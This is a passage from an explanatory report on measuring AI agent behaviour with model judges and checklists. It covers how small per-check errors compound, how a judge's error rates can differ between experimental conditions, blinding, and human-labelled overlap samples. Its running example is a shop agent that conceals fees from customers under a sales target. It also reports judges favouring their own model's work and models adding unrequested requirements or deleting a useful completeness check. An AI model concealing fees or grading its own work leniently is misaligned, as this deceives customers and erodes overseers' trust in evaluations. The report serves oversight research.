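One RAGTruth question was why Oracle, a software company, had two chief executives. According to the sources, its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. A model answered that Oracle had two because the founder stepped down. The annotators accepted this, but the judge failed it on a check that the answer draws no conclusions beyond the source. The judge failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions on that check alone, depending on the run.

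When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts. Unlike the all-must-pass rule, it apparently didn't let one doubtful inference outweigh everything else. Combining the answers in code ensures that the rule is applied exactly, which helps only if the rule is right.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose each check wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and a good output must pass all of them. If the errors are independent, the share that passes is the product of the individual pass rates. Two checks pass 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Five pass about 77%, and ten pass:

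0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose an output must pass ten checks that err independently, and each check correctly passes 95% of good outputs. Together, the checks reject about 40% of good outputs. Someone who examined them one at a time would probably see nothing wrong. To pass 95% of good outputs overall, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them.

The loss is smaller if the errors fall on the same outputs. In the extreme case, if all ten checks fail the same 5% of outputs, the checklist still passes 95%. In the security test, however, multiplying the pass rates for each system predicted the result to within 2 points across 12 versions of the checklists.

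A longer checklist can catch more flawed reports without failing more correct ones. The first two hand-written security checks caught 52.1% of flawed reports, the first four caught 74.0% and all six caught 100%. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8% throughout.

A more lenient rule can also help. Asgari and colleagues had Opus write another, shorter draft checklist, which passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Allowing one "no" raised this to 69.4%. But this rule also passes any output whose flaw only one check catches. It wouldn't suit the shop, where an agent that mentions a fee but leaves out the amount may fail only one check.

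### When most of the test cases are flawed

Researchers often test a judge by planting flaws in good outputs. If they make several copies of each output, each with a different kind of flaw, most of the test set is flawed, and a checklist that rejects everything looks accurate.

Asgari and colleagues' larger test set shows how misleading this can be. It included 12 reports that left out a problem the checklist writers had not known about. On this set, Opus's shorter draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written checklist caught 83.3%, missing exactly those 12 omissions, and passed 97.2% of correct reports. If 90% of the reports were flawed, their accuracy would be:

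- Opus's draft: 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89%
- Hand-written checklist: 0.9 × 83.3% + 0.1 × 97.2% ≈ 85%

The draft would appear better, even though it rejects nearly every correct report. With equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, its accuracy falls to 52%, while the hand-written checklist's rises to 90%. The shop has the opposite imbalance, which inflates the accuracy of a judge that never reports a concealed fee. In either case, the experimenter should publish both error rates.

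### Giving each check credit or blame

These rates describe the whole checklist, but the experimenter also needs to know which checks to fix or remove. Several checks may fail the same output, so counting each check's "no" answers isn't enough. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility among the checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among those who contributed to it.

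Imagine adding the checks to an empty checklist in random order. The output fails as soon as the first check that answers "no" joins the list. If three checks answer "no", each of them comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. In general, if n checks answer "no", each gets 1/n. This counts as credit if the output is flawed and as blame if it is correct. Asgari and colleagues give an example with four checks:

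| Output | Reference label | Checks answering "no" | Share for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 credit |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 credit |
| 4 | Correct | D | 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Check A must stay because only it catches output 1. Check D can go because, without it, output 4 would correctly pass and checks B and C would still catch output 3. The credits add up to three, the number of flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct outputs rejected.

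The calculation needs only the judge's stored answers and one reference label per output. But the shares change whenever someone removes a check. In the example, deleting either B or C is safe, but deleting both leaves only D to catch output 3. A check also gets no credit if the labelled outputs don't include the flaw it is meant to detect, even if that flaw is serious.

### Why the models' revisions drifted

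Asgari and colleagues also asked models to improve checklists over four rounds by looking for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The models saw the inventories but no labelled reports. The hand-written checks initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Opus revised them, they passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's version also passed 5.6%, and Sonnet's passed 63.9%. Most of the additions required advice on fixing the problems, which the task had not asked for.

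Opus had also revised its draft checklist after the researchers showed it 36 reports labelled pass or fail and the draft's mistakes on them. This single revision raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to over 80%, without missing any flawed reports the draft had caught. Opus inferred from the labels that advice was optional. It also added a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, which caught all 12 omissions that the hand-written checklist missed.

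When Opus reviewed this improved checklist without labels, it deleted that check for nearly every system, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of those omissions it caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. So the revisions could make a checklist too lenient as well as too strict.

Without labels, the models had no evidence of which requirements mattered, so they relied on their own idea of a good report. The instruction to fail incomplete reports may have encouraged some of the extra requirements, but it doesn't explain why Opus deleted a check for completeness. Of the 186 checks that models deleted across all the security revisions, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had contributed to rejecting correct ones.

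In one experiment, a model wrote a checklist that unnecessarily required reports to include advice, and the test cases it wrote did not expose the problem. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the checklist still rejected 94% of the real correct reports. The model had included advice in the test reports it meant to pass, so they met the requirement.

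The same thing happened with RAGTruth, where human labels helped Opus raise the share of unseen faithful texts that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of review without labels brought it down to 46.4%, because Opus again penalised small inaccuracies that the annotators had tolerated. People's standards can shift too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study, EvalGen, in which users changed their criteria as they graded.

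Restricting models to deleting or merging checks prevented the damage in the security test, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of consistent summaries passed by about 8 points. The researchers also tried screening each edit from the models' less restricted revisions. They protected every check that came from a person or from labels, and rejected edits that added grounds for blame or removed the only check that caught a particular problem. This kept nine of ten revised security checklists within 5 points of their starting quality, but on SummEdits the checklist that had been improved with labels still passed a share of consistent summaries 8 to 10 points lower than before. The shop's experimenter can more simply revise the checks against human labels from trial conversations in both conditions, then freeze them.

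### When a check suits one condition better than the other

A checklist puts the standard in writing, where anyone can inspect it, but scoring errors can still be more common in one condition than in another.

On RAGTruth, the ten checks passed 48.8% of the faithful summaries but only 33.8% of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question often meant combining several passages, and some of the checks penalised that. If a model combined passages more often in one condition than in another, the checklist could mark more answers as unfaithful in the first, even if the true rates were equal.

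A judge's errors can also depend on which model wrote the output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another's work using checks that a program could verify, such as whether code passed a given test. They counted how often a judge marked a check as passed when the output had failed it. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 1.8 times as often for its own work as for that of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did it 20 times as often.

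GPT-5 was right on 97% of the code checks overall, so its ratio is large partly because it rarely made such errors on other models' work. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the groups with enough data to calculate it. On simpler checks, such as whether a text contained commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias towards their own work.

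Other studies disagree about whether written criteria stop models from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions. They placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to the top than other judges did when given five written criteria, and 1.26 when given none. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 used a rubric to grade their own and each other's answers. Both gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher scores. This comparison covers only two models, so it is weak evidence against a general bias.

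The shop uses the same agent in both conditions, so the concern is how the sales target changes its writing. None of these studies changed an agent's style through its instructions while keeping its behaviour the same, so we can only infer the effect on the shop.

Suppose the agent properly discloses the fee and its amount in a set of conversations from each condition. Under the sales target, it also likes to write "just $15 more" about the price difference, which the judge sometimes misreads as a total without the fee, answering "no" to the fourth check. Say that each of the five checks wrongly gets a "no" in 1% of the neutral conversations, and that this rises to 10% for the fourth check under the sales target. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rates are:

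- Neutral: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%
- Sales target: 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 14%

The checklist would report about 9 points more concealment under the sales target, although the agent disclosed every fee in both sets.

A long sales message might lead a judge to make the opposite error and credit it with a disclosure that isn't there. In Sharma and colleagues' study, longer reports from two of the three agents tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. The longer reports may have met more criteria, or the judges may have been more generous to them because of their length.

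The experimenter can look for such problems by comparing how often each check gets a "no" in the two conditions. If the fourth check accounts for most of the difference, the next step is to read the passages the judge quoted for it. The experimenter can't tell from the answers alone whether the agent quoted misleading totals more often or the judge misread honest ones more often, so people have to label some of those conversations from both conditions.

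## Why does it matter whether the judge's mistakes differ between conditions?

In conversations where the agent had disclosed every fee, the misreading of "just $15 more" made the judge report concealment about 9 points more often under the sales target. A judge can make far more mistakes than that and still support a usable comparison, as long as its error rates are the same in both conditions.

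### From the true rate to the scored rate

Let p be the true share of conversations in one condition in which the agent concealed a fee, and let FP and FN be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates in that condition. Fiedler's formula for the judged rate, with sensitivity written as 1 − FN, then becomes

scored rate = (1 − FN) × p + FP × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p turns it into

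scored rate = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

The expression in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge. The judge in the first table of the shop experiment has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, so its J is 0.70. A judge that flags 30% of conversations at random has a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 70%, so its J is 0, and the measured concealment rate is 30% however often the agent conceals something.

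Subtracting the true rate from the scored rate gives the signed error:

signed error = FP × (1 − p) − FN × p

False alarms push the scored rate up and misses push it down. Each condition's scored rate is its true rate plus its signed error, so when the experimenter subtracts one scored rate from the other, the signed errors are subtracted too:

error in the contrast = signed error under the sales target − signed error under neutral instructions

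*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the same result for experiments that compare prompts. If a judge overstated concealment by 10 points in both conditions, both rates would be 10 points too high, but the difference between them would be correct.

### Equal error rates shrink the contrast

Suppose the judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% in both conditions, and the sales target really does double the rate of concealment:

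| Condition | True rate | Scored rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 22% | +2 points |
| Sales target | 40% | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 39% | −1 point |
| Contrast | 20 points | 17 points | −3 points |

Both scored rates include the constant 5%, so it cancels when we subtract them. The difference is J times the true contrast, or 0.85 × 20 = 17 points. The judge has the same error rates in both conditions, but the signed errors differ because the sales-target condition has more concealed fees to miss and fewer honest conversations to flag by mistake.

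This kind of error is fairly harmless. As long as J is above zero, a true contrast of zero stays at zero and a real effect keeps its direction. The experimenter understates the effect and needs more conversations to detect it, which becomes a serious problem when J is low. With a J of 0.25, a 20-point effect would look like a 5-point one. The shrinkage holds only on average, since in a small experiment the judge's mistakes may fall mostly in one condition by chance.

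### Unequal error rates can create a contrast

Now suppose the sales target has no effect, and the agent conceals a fee in 20% of conversations in both conditions. The judge still misses 10% of concealed fees. Its false-positive rate is 5% on neutral conversations but 20% on the longer, pushier ones that the sales target produces. With 400 conversations in each condition, the counts are:

| | Neutral | Sales target |
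|---|---|---|
| Fees really concealed | 80 | 80 |
| Concealed fees the judge catches | 72 | 72 |
| False alarms | 16 | 64 |
| Concealment the judge reports | 88 (22%) | 136 (34%) |

The experimenter would report that the sales target raises concealment by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 18, even though the target has no effect on concealment. Running more conversations would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

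The usual checks on the judge would look reassuring. It is right in 94% of neutral conversations and 82% of sales-target ones, or 88% overall, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.67. But you can't tell from the overall figures that two thirds of its mistakes are false alarms in sales-target conversations.

Differential error can also hide a real effect. Suppose the sales target raises the true rate of concealment from 20% to 40%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 5% in both conditions. The judge catches 90% of concealed fees without the target but only 50% with it, because the added sales talk makes them harder to detect. It would then report concealment rates of 22% without the target and 23% with it.

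Li splits the scored contrast in a way that covers all these cases:

scored contrast = J × true contrast + differential part

Here J is the judge's value in the neutral condition. The differential part is the rise in the false-positive rate times the share of sales-target conversations without concealment, minus the rise in the false-negative rate times the share with concealment. In the example with no real effect, it is 0.15 × 0.80, or 12 points. In the example with the hidden effect, it is −0.40 × 0.40, or −16 points, which nearly cancels the 17 points the judge would otherwise have reported. If the differential part has the opposite sign to the true contrast and is larger in magnitude than J times that contrast, the reported effect has the wrong sign.

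When the true difference between conditions is small, most of the measured difference can come from the judge making different mistakes in each condition. An experimenter looking for a 3-point effect therefore needs much more evidence that the judge's error rates match than one looking for a 50-point effect.

### What epidemiologists already knew

Medical researchers worked this out long before language models were used as judges. Bross (1954) considered large surveys of mental health, where researchers can rarely get a psychiatrist's diagnosis of everyone. They might instead classify people by a cut-off score on a questionnaire, which can label many healthy people as ill and many ill people as healthy. An experimenter who replaces human readers with a model judge similarly accepts some mistakes in order to score more responses.

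Epidemiologists call an error non-differential if it is equally common in the groups they compare, such as people exposed to a chemical and people who weren't. Non-differential error biases the measured difference between groups towards zero, while differential error can bias it in either direction, a distinction Li credits to Bross and to Copeland and colleagues (1977).

False alarms often bias a comparison more than misses do. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* found that, at realistic error rates for medical screening, false-positive rates caused most of the bias, especially when they differed between the groups. The formula for signed error suggests why. If the true rate is 20%, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the scored rate by 0.8 points, while raising the false-negative rate by one point lowers it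 by only 0.2. Concealment, lying and sabotage are usually rare in experiments on AI behaviour, so a small difference in false-alarm rates between conditions can matter a lot. Misses matter more for outcomes that occur in most runs, such as solving an easy task.

### A prompt effect that mostly disappeared

Crayton's own experiment shows the problem when comparing prompts. Six models were each given several prompts and asked about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The outcome was whether the model made an unsupported factual claim about the invented subject. Rules scored the clear responses, and a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the ambiguous ones.

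To check this scorer, Crayton had another model, Mistral Large 3, label 48 responses from each of six conditions. The scorer matched 92.4% of these labels, and the scorer's F1 score was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% in another (7 of 21). With so few responses per condition, a statistical test could not rule out equal true rates (p = 0.105).

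A larger check of 300 pairings of a model with a question, each with responses to four follow-up prompts, gave clearer evidence. One follow-up neutrally asked the model to reconsider its answer, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. According to the automatic scorer, expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. By Mistral's labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The 7.0-point gap between the two estimates had an interval from 1.3 to 12.8, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

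Two other contrasts kept their direction. A prompt that also insisted that the thing existed and asked for an unhedged answer raised the rate by 11.3 points when measured with the scorer and 7.0 when measured with Mistral. The third contrast was nearly the same with both, at −16.3 and −16.7 points. Within a single experiment, then, the same scorer was adequate for one comparison and misleading for another.

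Mistral's labels are not ground truth, and Mistral too may make different mistakes under different prompts. The disputed effect was also 2.3 points when measured with a second model, MiniMax M3. This makes it less likely that the result comes from an error specific to Mistral, but both models could be making the same mistake.

### How a condition changes the judge's errors

A judge's error rates can differ between conditions even if it has the same weakness in both, because one condition may produce more of the material it judges badly. Earlier sections described judges that favoured padded answers and longer reports that tended to score higher. If the sales target makes the agent's messages longer, a consistent bias towards length will affect scores differently in the two conditions.

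The direction of the judge's errors is hard to predict, because a long message can make the judge miss a real disclosure or see one that isn't there. A pushy tone may make it suspect concealment, while a warm tone may make the agent seem honest. The experimenter can't assume that these effects cancel out.

A confident tone might also mislead a judge. Li cites a study in which agents' confident closing messages led judges to believe that failed tasks had succeeded, and tests this in a randomised experiment on code. The judges saw patches from 21 coding agents on 100 tasks in three versions: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with the same agent's closing message from a different task.

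When the judges also saw the agent's own message, the share of failed patches they accepted changed by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of the three intervals went above +3.5 points, so a large average effect is unlikely in this setting, although the effect might vary between agents. But these judges could check the message against the code. The shop's judge relies mainly on the agent's messages, so the agent's confidence may influence it more.

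A judge's mistakes may also differ between conditions because it is built on the same model as some of the agents, or a related one. Pombal and colleagues found that some judges were too generous to their own model's work. Li found mixed evidence on AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled collection of web tasks. A judge built on Claude 3.7 accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of 14 such comparisons were statistically distinguishable from zero, so self-preference may have been modest or absent.

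The condition can also change which cases the judge has to decide. Suppose the shop's judge misses 30% of concealed fees in complicated exchanges and 5% in simple ones, whatever the agent's instructions. With neutral instructions, the agent conceals 30 fees in complicated exchanges and 10 in simple ones. Under the sales target, it conceals 30 in complicated exchanges and 70 in simple ones. The judge then misses about 24% of the concealed fees in the neutral condition and 12.5% under the sales target. Its miss rate for each type of exchange is the same in both conditions, but its overall miss rate differs, so the measured difference between conditions can be wrong.

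Scorers that combine rules with a judge have a similar weakness. If the rules are always correct and the judge errs on 10% of the conversations it reads, the scorer's error rate is 2% when a fifth of the conversations go to the judge and 5% when half do. Crayton points out that the wording of a prompt can change both the judge's accuracy and how often the scorer uses the judge.

### When the judge knows the condition

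An experimenter may also reveal to the judge, deliberately or by accident, which condition it is scoring, for example by including the agent's instructions in the transcript. The judge might then treat "standard terms apply" as concealment when those instructions set a sales target, and as careless wording when they don't.

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on this kind of bias. In some trials, one set of assessors knows which patients received the new treatment, and a second, blinded set does not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

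They compared odds ratios, here the odds of treatment failure with the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the benefit by 36%. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51. The results varied widely between trials, and in six of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

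The failure counts show differential error. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups (563 instead of 686), but 35% fewer in the treatment groups (421 instead of 649). In the typical trial with relevant data, the two sets of assessors disagreed about 28% of the treated patients and 16% of the controls. Yet in the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results, so a few mistakes can create such a difference if they mostly favour one side.

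Later reviews broadly agree, but blinding seems to matter mainly for outcomes that require judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no average effect of blinding when it combined objective and subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 1.01. For subjective outcomes, it reports that trials without blinding exaggerated effects on measurement scales, in the time until an event and in yes-or-no outcomes, though each of those results comes from a single review.

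Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients is also more reliable than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, because blinded trials may be better run in other ways, as Hróbjartsson explains in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*. *The impact of blinding on trial results* similarly rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty and the evidence from comparisons between trials as low-certainty. The comparisons within trials suggest that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits.

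These results are about people, who may hope that a treatment works. A language model has no personal stake in the shop experiment, and the size of the medical bias is a poor guide to the size of any bias in a judge. But the text that a model reads does affect its answers, and hiding the agent's instructions from the judge takes almost no effort. KnownLieBench already hides them. The experimenter should also remove file names and labels that identify the condition, and keep the hypothesis out of the judge's prompt.

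Hiding the prompt from the judge may not hide the condition. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors could work out the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed ceramic material that only the new procedure used. The shop's sales talk could also reveal the condition. To check for this, the experimenter can ask a separate model to guess the condition from what the judge will see. If it guesses much better than chance, the judge could too.

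Cutting the sales talk before the judge reads the messages would hide the condition better, but it could also remove a disclosure in the same sentence, or a claim that made the disclosure misleading. Even perfect blinding would remove only the errors that come from knowing the condition. The judge could still misread the agent's words, such as "just $15 more".

### Capable agents and convincing failures

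Some of the clearest evidence that judges' error rates differ between models comes from a study that hid the models' names from the judges. In Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), *CulturalRiddles*, native speakers graded models' answers to riddles in 48 languages, and two model judges graded many of the same answers. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. These were the two strongest models, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the judges as lenient towards them. One judge was also a Gemini model, but the other was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so favouring related models probably isn't the only reason for the leniency.

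Li tested the link between capability and judging errors much more thoroughly. The main study used 35 publicly released coding agents, all built on mini-SWE-agent, simple software that lets a language model work through a command line. The agents differed in their models, settings such as reasoning effort, and versions of mini-SWE-agent. Each had attempted the same 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The weakest agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the strongest 77.6%, as measured by the projects' tests.

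Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, saw the project's name, the bug report and the patch. They did not see the agent's name, its other work or the test results, and they could not run the code. All three gave verdicts on 8,743 of the 8,750 patches. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

Across the 35 agents, the judges' error rates were:

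| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median | Range across agents | Working patches rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The ranges alone don't show that the judges' errors depended on the agent, because agents fail different tasks and some failures are harder to spot than others. Li therefore compared patches for the same task with the same test result. The judges still accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the less capable half. On the same tasks, the correlation between an agent's solve rate and the chance that a judge accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82 across the judges.

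Weak agents sometimes submitted empty patches, which the judges always rejected, but excluding those patches lowered the correlation only to 0.78. Li later ran the same judges on eight agents built on different software, OpenHands, and found a correlation of 0.94. This test used the same 250 tasks, so it extends the finding to other agents but not to other kinds of work.

Perhaps a capable model's wrong patch has fewer obvious flaws. Li's data don't establish this, because the agents differed in many ways besides capability.

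### What this did to comparisons between versions

Developers often have to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, and Li then asked how the errors affected that decision. Li had chosen 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting the main verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons.

The differential part was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons. Li also simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, by shuffling each judge's verdicts among agents that had the same test result on the same task. The differential part was detectable in only about 1% of the simulated comparisons.

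The most striking case was an upgrade to the software and settings around Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the tests, the new version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini judged it 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points better, and both intervals excluded zero. This resembles the invented example in which the judge reports 12 points of concealment that isn't there.

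On average, the differential part favoured the new version by 6.8 points, but the judges overstated the improvement by only 2.8 points. The overstatement was smaller because most new versions really were better, and the judges' low J (medians between 0.19 and 0.38) shrank those real gains. The judges also accepted the new versions' failures more often than the old versions' failures, which more than offset the shrinkage. The judged improvement can therefore look about right even when both errors are large.

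These errors affected decisions less than one might expect. The judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge reported a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests had detected. In six of the eight, the new version also did better on the tests, though not clearly, so those judges may have been overconfident about improvements that were real. The judges and the tests never showed clear changes in opposite directions.

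That disagreement rate of 18% was lower than in the simulations, where the judge disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons. A judge with equal error rates and a low J misses many real improvements, while the real judges' bias towards capable agents often pushed the result in the right direction. That bias doesn't help a developer whose new version is no better than the old one.

The absence of clear reversals is specific to these coding agents. On τ-bench, as described earlier, GPT-6 Sol confidently rated the agent that completed fewer tasks as the better one. The other three judges erred in the opposite direction. They accepted Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks, and exaggerated Claude's 9-point lead in the retail tasks to between 11 and 21 points. An experimenter who knows only that a judge's errors differ between conditions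 therefore can't tell which way to adjust a result, and correcting one agent's results with error rates measured on another can make them less accurate.

The coding result also depends on the tests being right, or at least wrong equally often for every agent. If the tests rejected good patches from capable agents more often, the judges would appear to favour those agents' failures when they were correctly accepting good patches. GPT-5.5's review of a sample of patches found no sign of this. The patches it flagged as wrongly rejected were no more common among capable agents, and adjusting for these flags barely changed the link between capability and acceptance. Li has also prepared 489 patches for two people to review without seeing the test results, but neither has supplied labels yet.

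## How do human labels in each condition show whether judge disagreement tracks the condition?

People have to label some of the conversations the judge scored to find out whether a reported rise in concealment comes from the agent or from the judge. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on testing changes to AI products before release, points out that human-labelled samples from both conditions can be used to estimate or bound an error that depends on the condition.

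The overlap sample is the set of conversations that both the judge and people label. It needs to include conversations with the sales target as well as neutral ones, because it is meant to test whether the judge behaves the same way in both.

### Choosing the conversations

The experimenter should draw the sample at random within each condition, for example 100 of the 400 neutral conversations and 100 of the 400 sales-target ones. Reading only the conversations that the judge flagged would be faster but wouldn't reveal concealed fees that the judge missed.

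Both halves should contain the same customer requests where possible. If the agent handled a kettle request under both sets of instructions, both conversations go into the sample. Harder requests in one half then can't explain a difference in the judge's errors. Pairing can also make the estimate more precise, because a judge that misreads a complicated exchange may misread it in both conditions, and the two mistakes cancel in the subtraction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates this by varying how far a judge's error on one item carries over between conditions. If the judge's errors in the two conditions are unrelated, pairing adds little precision.

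Having readers label conversations that are likely to fool the judge, such as those where it answered "cannot tell", helps to find failures and fix the checks. But such a sample can't show how often the judge errs in the whole experiment.

Crayton compared prompts about invented cities, films and scientists, and tested the scorer on both a balanced sample and a difficult one. The scorer's F1 was 0.916 on 288 responses balanced across conditions and models, but 0.669 on 550 chosen to include many difficult ones. Under the neutral prompt, 96% of the scorer's positive labels matched the reference labels in the balanced sample, compared with 67% in the difficult one.

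The choice of sample even reversed the difference between two prompts. Compared with the other prompt, the one called "Authority" appeared to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 22.9 points among ordinary responses but lower it by 19.0 points among difficult ones. The difference measured with the reference labels also changed sign, from +25.0 to −5.0, so the reversal doesn't come only from the scorer. The experimenter should therefore keep the difficult responses in a separate sample and leave them out of the counts.

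### Labelling without knowing the condition

The readers should use the same written definition as the judge, and they shouldn't know the condition or the judge's verdict. A reader who knows about the sales target may look harder for concealment, much as unblinded assessors in clinical trials tended to favour the new treatment. A reader who sees the judge's verdict may go along with it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

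The experimenter can shuffle all 200 conversations together and remove the agent's instructions. The sales talk will still reveal the condition in some of them. To check how well the blinding worked, the experimenter can ask readers to guess the condition after they have labelled a conversation.

In the shop experiment, a second person should independently label part of the sample, say 50 conversations from each condition. This part has to cover both conditions because people may find disclosures harder to recognise amid sales talk. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used a second labeller in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how 14 models respond when a user disputes their answer. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

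### Reading the counts

Suppose the readers and the judge produce these invented counts for outcome B:

| | Neutral | Sales target |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed according to both (true positives) | 18 | 18 |
| Concealed according to the judge only (false positives) | 4 | 16 |
| Concealed according to the readers only (false negatives) | 2 | 2 |
| Not concealed according to either (true negatives) | 76 | 64 |
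| Agreement | 94% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Concealment rate, readers | 20% | 20% |
| Concealment rate, judge | 22% | 34% |
| Signed error | +2 points | +14 points |

The readers find the same rate of concealment in both conditions, but the judge's labels show a rise of 12 points. Because the readers' rate doesn't change, that rise equals the difference between the judge's signed errors in the two conditions. Pooling the two columns would again hide this difference.

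The judge disagrees with the human labels more often in the sales-target condition because it raises more false alarms there. It misses 2 of 20 concealed fees in each condition, but it wrongly flags 16 of the 80 honest conversations in the sales-target condition (20%), compared with 4 of 80 in the neutral condition (5%).

Chance could produce a gap like this, so the experimenter needs to test it. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time if the judge had the same false-positive rate in both conditions. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25, so the judge very probably raises more false alarms under the sales target.

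It is less certain how much this distorts the contrast. The difference in signed error is 12 points, with an interval from about 3 to 21. With these labels, the experimenter can reject the judge's 12-point rise as evidence of an effect, but can't rule out a real effect of several points in either direction.

These calculations treat the conversations as unrelated. If the sample consists of pairs, the experimenter should resample whole pairs to get the interval. This interval will usually be narrower when the judge makes the same mistakes on both members of a pair.

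### The same agreement, opposite mistakes

In that example, agreement fell from 94% to 82%, so anyone who calculated it separately for each condition would have noticed something. The next example is less obliging. The readers find a concealed fee in half of the conversations in each condition:

| | Neutral | Sales target |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 50 |
| False positives | 0 | 10 |
| False negatives | 10 | 0 |
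| True negatives | 50 | 40 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Concealment rate, judge | 40% | 60% |
| Signed error | −10 points | +10 points |

The judge's labels show a 20-point effect where the human labels show none, yet agreement and kappa are identical in the two conditions. This can happen because agreement counts false alarms and misses equally, while a false alarm raises the measured concealment rate and a miss lowers it. An experimenter who publishes only agreement by condition therefore leaves out what readers need to check the difference between conditions.

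### Why kappa depends on how common the outcome is

Kappa can also differ between conditions when the judge's error rates don't. This table shows a judge that always has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%:

| True rate of concealment | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 66.8% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 0.61 |
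| 2% | 94.9% | 91.6% | 0.40 |

When concealment is rare, the judge and the readers both answer "not concealed" nearly every time, so they would agree on most conversations by chance. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, which is what kappa measures, so a few false alarms lower it sharply. If the sales target raised concealment from 2% to 20% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.82, and the judge would seem much better at scoring sales talk.

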